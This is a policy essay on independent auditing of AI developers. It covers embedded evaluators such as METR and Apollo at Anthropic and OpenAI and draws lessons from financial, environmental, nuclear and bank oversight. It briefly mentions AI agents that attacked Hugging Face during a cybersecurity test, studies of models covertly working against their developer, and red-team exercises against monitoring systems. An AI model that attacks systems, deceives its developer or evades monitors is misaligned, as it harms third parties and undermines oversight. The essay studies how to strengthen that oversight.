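Brundage and colleagues point out that AI auditors have no generally accepted criteria as detailed as the accounting rules that financial auditors use to check a company's accounts. In the example of the 40 controls, the internal and external auditors might agree that an engineer took two hours to answer an alert but disagree about whether that was too long. With no agreed limit, the company could choose the more convenient opinion. Auditors can use the company's own policy instead, but it may be vague.

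Auditors also need to know how large a problem must be before it changes their conclusion. In finance, a mistake is material if it is big enough to affect the decisions of people who use the accounts. For AI, there is no consensus on how much a model must change before an earlier finding stops being valid. A year's accounts cover a period that has ended, whereas a developer can weaken a filter the day after an auditor tests it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions each finding depends on, and to treat the finding as lapsed when those conditions change.

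The first step of the financial procedure, judging the internal auditors, will be difficult because a team newly formed under the White House Accord has no past reports to inspect and no record of standing up to executives. In the first year, the external auditors should rely on very little of the team's work, however capable its members are.

Sole responsibility could also deter good auditors. An AI auditor may be a small organisation that could not survive a lawsuit over a model used by hundreds of millions of people. Brundage and colleagues worry that such auditors will refuse to examine the most dangerous systems. They suggest some legal protection for auditors who follow established good practice, but not so much that neither the auditor nor the developer is liable for harm.

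A good standard for AI audits would not be enough without inspections of the auditors. In financial auditing, American inspectors found many cases in which external auditors relied on other people's work more than the risk justified, according to IIA Netherlands' *The PCAOB monitors compliance with Auditing Standard No. 5*. Some of these cases involved accounting entries that managers could have manipulated. Some auditors had done little or nothing to find out whether the people they relied on were competent, even though this was the first step in the written standard they had to follow.

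Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body modelled on the PCAOB. It would set government-approved standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. California's new process for validating AI auditors is a start, but it checks auditors' qualifications and doesn't reopen finished audits to see whether the evidence supports the opinion. An inspector could begin by repeating a sample of the annual audits that Illinois will require.

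## External evaluators who work inside the company

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside researchers work inside the company with some of the same tools as employees. Unlike a financial auditor, who tests a sample of a company's work and leaves, these embedded evaluators stay and can ask the engineer who wrote a log entry what it means. But they see only what the company lets them see, and most need its agreement before they publish certain evidence.

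### From the pledges to the contracts

Outsiders were testing AI models before any evaluators worked inside the companies. OpenAI, for example, has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that external evaluators often get limited access and information, and little time. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

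On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging AI developers to slow the improvement of their models. Clubic's French report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describes embedded evaluators as the first step in his plan. Amodei wanted them to be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". The same day, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access, and the company said soon afterwards that the evaluators should have "editorial independence".

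In private, Anthropic and OpenAI were more cautious. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. The negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another while there. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

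The fear of leaks is reasonable. METR, the non-profit evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

### What the evaluators agreed to

Anthropic was the first to settle its arrangements. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access. The six team members have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that employees can talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

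Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that the two agreed on beforehand. METR can tell the public whether it thinks a removal was justified.

Other evaluators have weaker rights. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers. Evaluators on the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is on this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators on the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator on the top tier. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access after its review. This is a sensible way to build trust, but it also gives a new evaluator a reason to avoid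 annoying the company while it waits.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, and Transluce is a research lab that builds tools for examining them. The table draws on the companies' and evaluators' announcements, including those that thezvi quotes, and on reports by ITPro and Reuters.

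| Evaluator | Scope | Access | Length | Who pays | Who may redact | Public output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Close to that of in-house risk assessors | From October 2026 | METR's donors | Anthropic, in narrow categories agreed beforehand | METR's own assessments, with no veto |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Model tests, simulated attacks, checks on whether models behave as intended | Limited at first | Under discussion in October | Unclear; Accenture is a business partner | Anthropic, which approves reports by new evaluators | Under discussion in October |
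| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four claims about whether models covertly work against OpenAI | Selected models, code, training data and staff | Four months | Unclear | OpenAI, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | First phase | Unclear | OpenAI, for confidential information | Some findings; mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |
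| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; probably a second study of its monitoring | Saved models, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | First phase | METR's donors | OpenAI, for confidential information | Report to follow |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance | First phase | Unclear | OpenAI, for confidential information | Report to follow |

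METR's agreement with Anthropic lets it look into almost any safety practice, which puts its access near the middle of the four AI Assurance Levels. Its agreement with OpenAI lets it set its own priorities, but only within one training run. A narrow question is easier to answer well, and readers know what the answer covers. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a cybersecurity test, and an evaluator studying a single training run might never have looked at the test's environment.

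### When an employee tells Apollo something

An unusual rule in Apollo's agreement bars Apollo from publishing information from its discussions with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a weekend. Apollo would first look for a gap in the monitoring records, and could report any gap it found, subject to redactions. But OpenAI may withhold information because of security risks, technical difficulty or intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If OpenAI withheld these records, Apollo would have to ask for an attestation. If OpenAI declined to give one, Apollo could tell readers that its conclusion about monitoring was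 weaker as a result, but not that the monitor had been off.

The rule has a fair purpose. Employees can misremember events or repeat rumours, and a company can reasonably object to an evaluator publishing such claims as findings. A formal statement from OpenAI is also more useful than an anonymous remark, because others can hold OpenAI to it later.

However, the rule lets the company being evaluated decide which employees' accounts reach the public. This matters most for knowledge that nobody has written down, such as who would actually answer an alert at night. Anthropic's own team had to talk to hundreds of people to learn such things for its first sabotage report. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. Even the employees it chooses may be guarded, because OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute partly about their contact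 with METR.

Apollo could make the refusals more informative by publishing how many attestations it requested and how many OpenAI declined. One refusal out of 30 would probably mean little, but 20 out of 30 would suggest that the interviews had turned up a lot that OpenAI did not want to confirm.

### The complaint that OpenAI fell short

In thezvi's view, OpenAI's four agreements may well satisfy the White House Accord but do not meet Altman's earlier, stronger pledge, which OpenAI's announcement did not mention. He still welcomes the agreements because the assessors are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily.

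Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher. It objects that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessment team and chooses which staff they meet, and that each assessor has different terms. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. The magazine is not a neutral critic, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. But the article's main facts come from announcements by OpenAI and the assessors, which anyone can check.

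METR had already described employee-like access in October, when it wrote that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. It also asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about any limits. Anthropic's agreement comes close to this standard, but OpenAI's agreements don't, although they let assessors study unreleased models and training data that outsiders rarely see. OpenAI calls this a first phase and Apollo calls its part a pilot, so the second round of agreements will be a better test of Altman's pledge.

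### How much the public gets to read

Good access does not guarantee an informative public report. From mid-August to late October, METR used internal data and employee interviews to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This project was separate from the embedded arrangement and began before it, but it is the best example so far of what happens when an outsider learns a developer's confidential information.

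NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was a large part of the reason. Readers can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

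Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, and so increase the risk that worried METR. This is a serious argument, but the cuts also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets, so outsiders can't tell how many of the cuts it justifies.

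By contrast, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used an earlier style of review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or cut any part of it, but it made no cuts, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The number of redactions is a poor measure of a developer's openness because these reviewers had seen far less and so had less confidential information to reveal.

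A better sign of independence is whether the evaluator publishes findings that are unwelcome to the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

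The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is less reassuring. OpenAI first offered the investigators, who came from METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, two days on site, then extended this to six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI, but stood by their findings. They also disclosed that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this worry had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. They deserve credit for admitting this. OpenAI did not have to threaten them, because they knew it would decide whether to invite them again.

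Evaluators also have more material than they can read. The Hugging Face investigators used AI agents for much of their analysis, and Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, described the agents' output as often wrong or overconfident. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI developer and will spend most of their time keeping up.

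A small team can still find specific faults. According to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems in early 2026, and two people from METR and Redwood later spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring. Both exercises exposed new vulnerabilities. Six people can probably do a dozen such exercises in a year, but they can't vouch for what they haven't examined.

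### Money and other ties

In September, evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter that more than 200 researchers have signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Reuters summarises the main demands as independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. An evaluator with all three could still be lenient with a company that pays it, so commercial ties need separate rules.

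METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment for its evaluations. It is funded by donations, and in August it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months. But METR acknowledges that the companies it works with have provided access and tokens (free use of their models), which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. If a developer withdrew these, METR could pay to use the developer's public models but couldn't buy access to unreleased ones. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

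Accenture, a large consulting company, has a different problem because it is also Anthropic's business partner. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. The two companies have also each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Anthropic's criteria require an evaluator to hold no equity in Anthropic and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic, so it may well meet these criteria. But the Accenture executives responsible for the partnership would not welcome a damning report on Anthropic from their colleagues at Faculty.

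Goodfire's work for OpenAI looks more like consulting than evaluation, as thezvi notes, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, although it may expect another offer.

The White House Accord does not settle any of these questions. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining independence, saying who is qualified or explaining how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One of her examples of a conflict is a firm that evaluates safety controls it helped to design, as Accenture could do if Faculty examined safeguards from the joint programme. Her description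 of the gap is accurate, though she runs Schellman, which sells accredited assurance services and would gain business if the government required the qualifications she recommends.

She wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start and to have their work reviewed by someone independent. Disclosure would help readers decide how much to trust a report, but the developer could still choose its evaluator.

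### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should choose and pay the evaluator comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported too many violations risked losing clients.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested a different system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They divided 473 factories at random into two groups for two years. The control group kept the old system. For the other 233 factories, the researchers made four changes:

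1. They assigned the auditors at random, so a factory could not pick a lenient one.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. They sent engineers to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more if the repeat measurements showed that their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

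Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly only where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest people. The factories also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, mostly at the dirtiest plants, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out about their pollution.

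The researchers made the changes at the same time, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. It also concerned a quantity that a second engineer can remeasure the next week, whereas there is no such simple check on whether an AI model would deceive its developer. An evaluator who reports "no sign of deception" could be wrong for years without anyone noticing, which makes honest reporting harder to reward.

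AI developers still choose their own embedded evaluators, as companies chose their auditors under the old Gujarat system. METR refuses payment, but that addresses only part of the problem. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and an outside body could assign evaluators at random. Perhaps half a dozen organisations are qualified, so the same ones would often be assigned, but none would owe its place to the company it was examining. The body could also have a second team repeat part of each assessment, at least where rechecking is easy, such as testing whether a monitor catches a staged attack.

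### Nuclear inspectors and bank supervisors

Governments have long placed their own inspectors inside companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has kept resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s, usually at least two at each site. Federal rules give them the same immediate access as regular plant employees and forbid plant staff from warning each other that an inspector has arrived. Plant owners pay fees that cover most of the NRC's budget, but they don't choose their inspectors, and inspectors can't own shares in the companies they inspect.

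The NRC normally moves an inspector to another plant after seven years at most, before friendships and habits become too strong. Its managers also visit the sites and consider whether the inspectors are still objective. The agency loses some knowledge each time an experienced inspector leaves a plant, which is the trade-off between independence and knowledge that Thompson described.

Resident inspectors can still miss a serious danger. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The damage had grown for years while resident inspectors worked at the site. They had access to the whole plant, but nobody had looked closely at the right place or understood the warning signs.

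Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators with the examiners that regulators station at large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The comparison also gives some reason for concern. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had not done more to prevent it. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) found that they had been too deferential to the banks. One employee told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Many supervisors were also afraid to contradict their superiors, and the search for consensus weakened their findings.

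Beim relied on a modest number of interviews, so his report can't show how common the problem was. But if capture can begin within three weeks, rotation after seven years is far too late to prevent it, and even Apollo's four-month stay is long enough for it to begin. Beim recommended hiring experts who were willing to speak up and encouraging them to do so. For an embedded evaluator, that encouragement has to come from the evaluator's own organisation.

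Anthropic's security rules make it harder for METR to notice if its embedded team has become too trusting. The team works in isolation to protect Anthropic's secrets, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see what it is doing. METR could give one senior person who does not work at Anthropic's offices enough access to question the team's conclusions, as the NRC's managers do with resident inspectors.

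### Whom embedded evaluators answer to

Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners work for agencies that can fine a company or restrict its business, but an embedded evaluator can do neither. In the hypothetical release case, an evaluator with METR's access could study the three failed tests and talk to the people who wrote them, perhaps in time to tell the executives which tests were faulty. If the executives released the model anyway, the evaluator could only publish its disagreement, possibly without the best evidence.

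In Bovens' terms, the evaluator is part of a forum that can sanction the developer only by damaging its reputation. It is less clear who holds the evaluator accountable for doing the job badly.

Professional accountability hardly exists for embedded evaluators. They need no licence, and no tribunal can discipline one who ignores an obvious danger. SecureBio has written principles for its own assessments and hopes other evaluators will follow them. They include publishing an independent report alongside the company's and correcting errors openly. These principles could be the start of a professional code, but so far only SecureBio can enforce them.

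Process-based accountability for these evaluators mainly covers confidentiality. Contracts bind METR's team to protect Anthropic's confidential information, so a leak could have legal consequences. An evaluator that overlooks or understates a danger risks only its reputation and its donors' support, and outsiders may never discover the mistake because they can't see the evidence. An evaluator that is unsure whether to mention something therefore has a stronger reason to leave it out.

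Inspections like those Brundage and colleagues propose for auditors would change that balance, provided the inspector could read the unredacted report and ask why a finding was missing or mild. Developers would have to trust another group with their secrets, so the most likely inspector would be a government body with its own secrecy rules.
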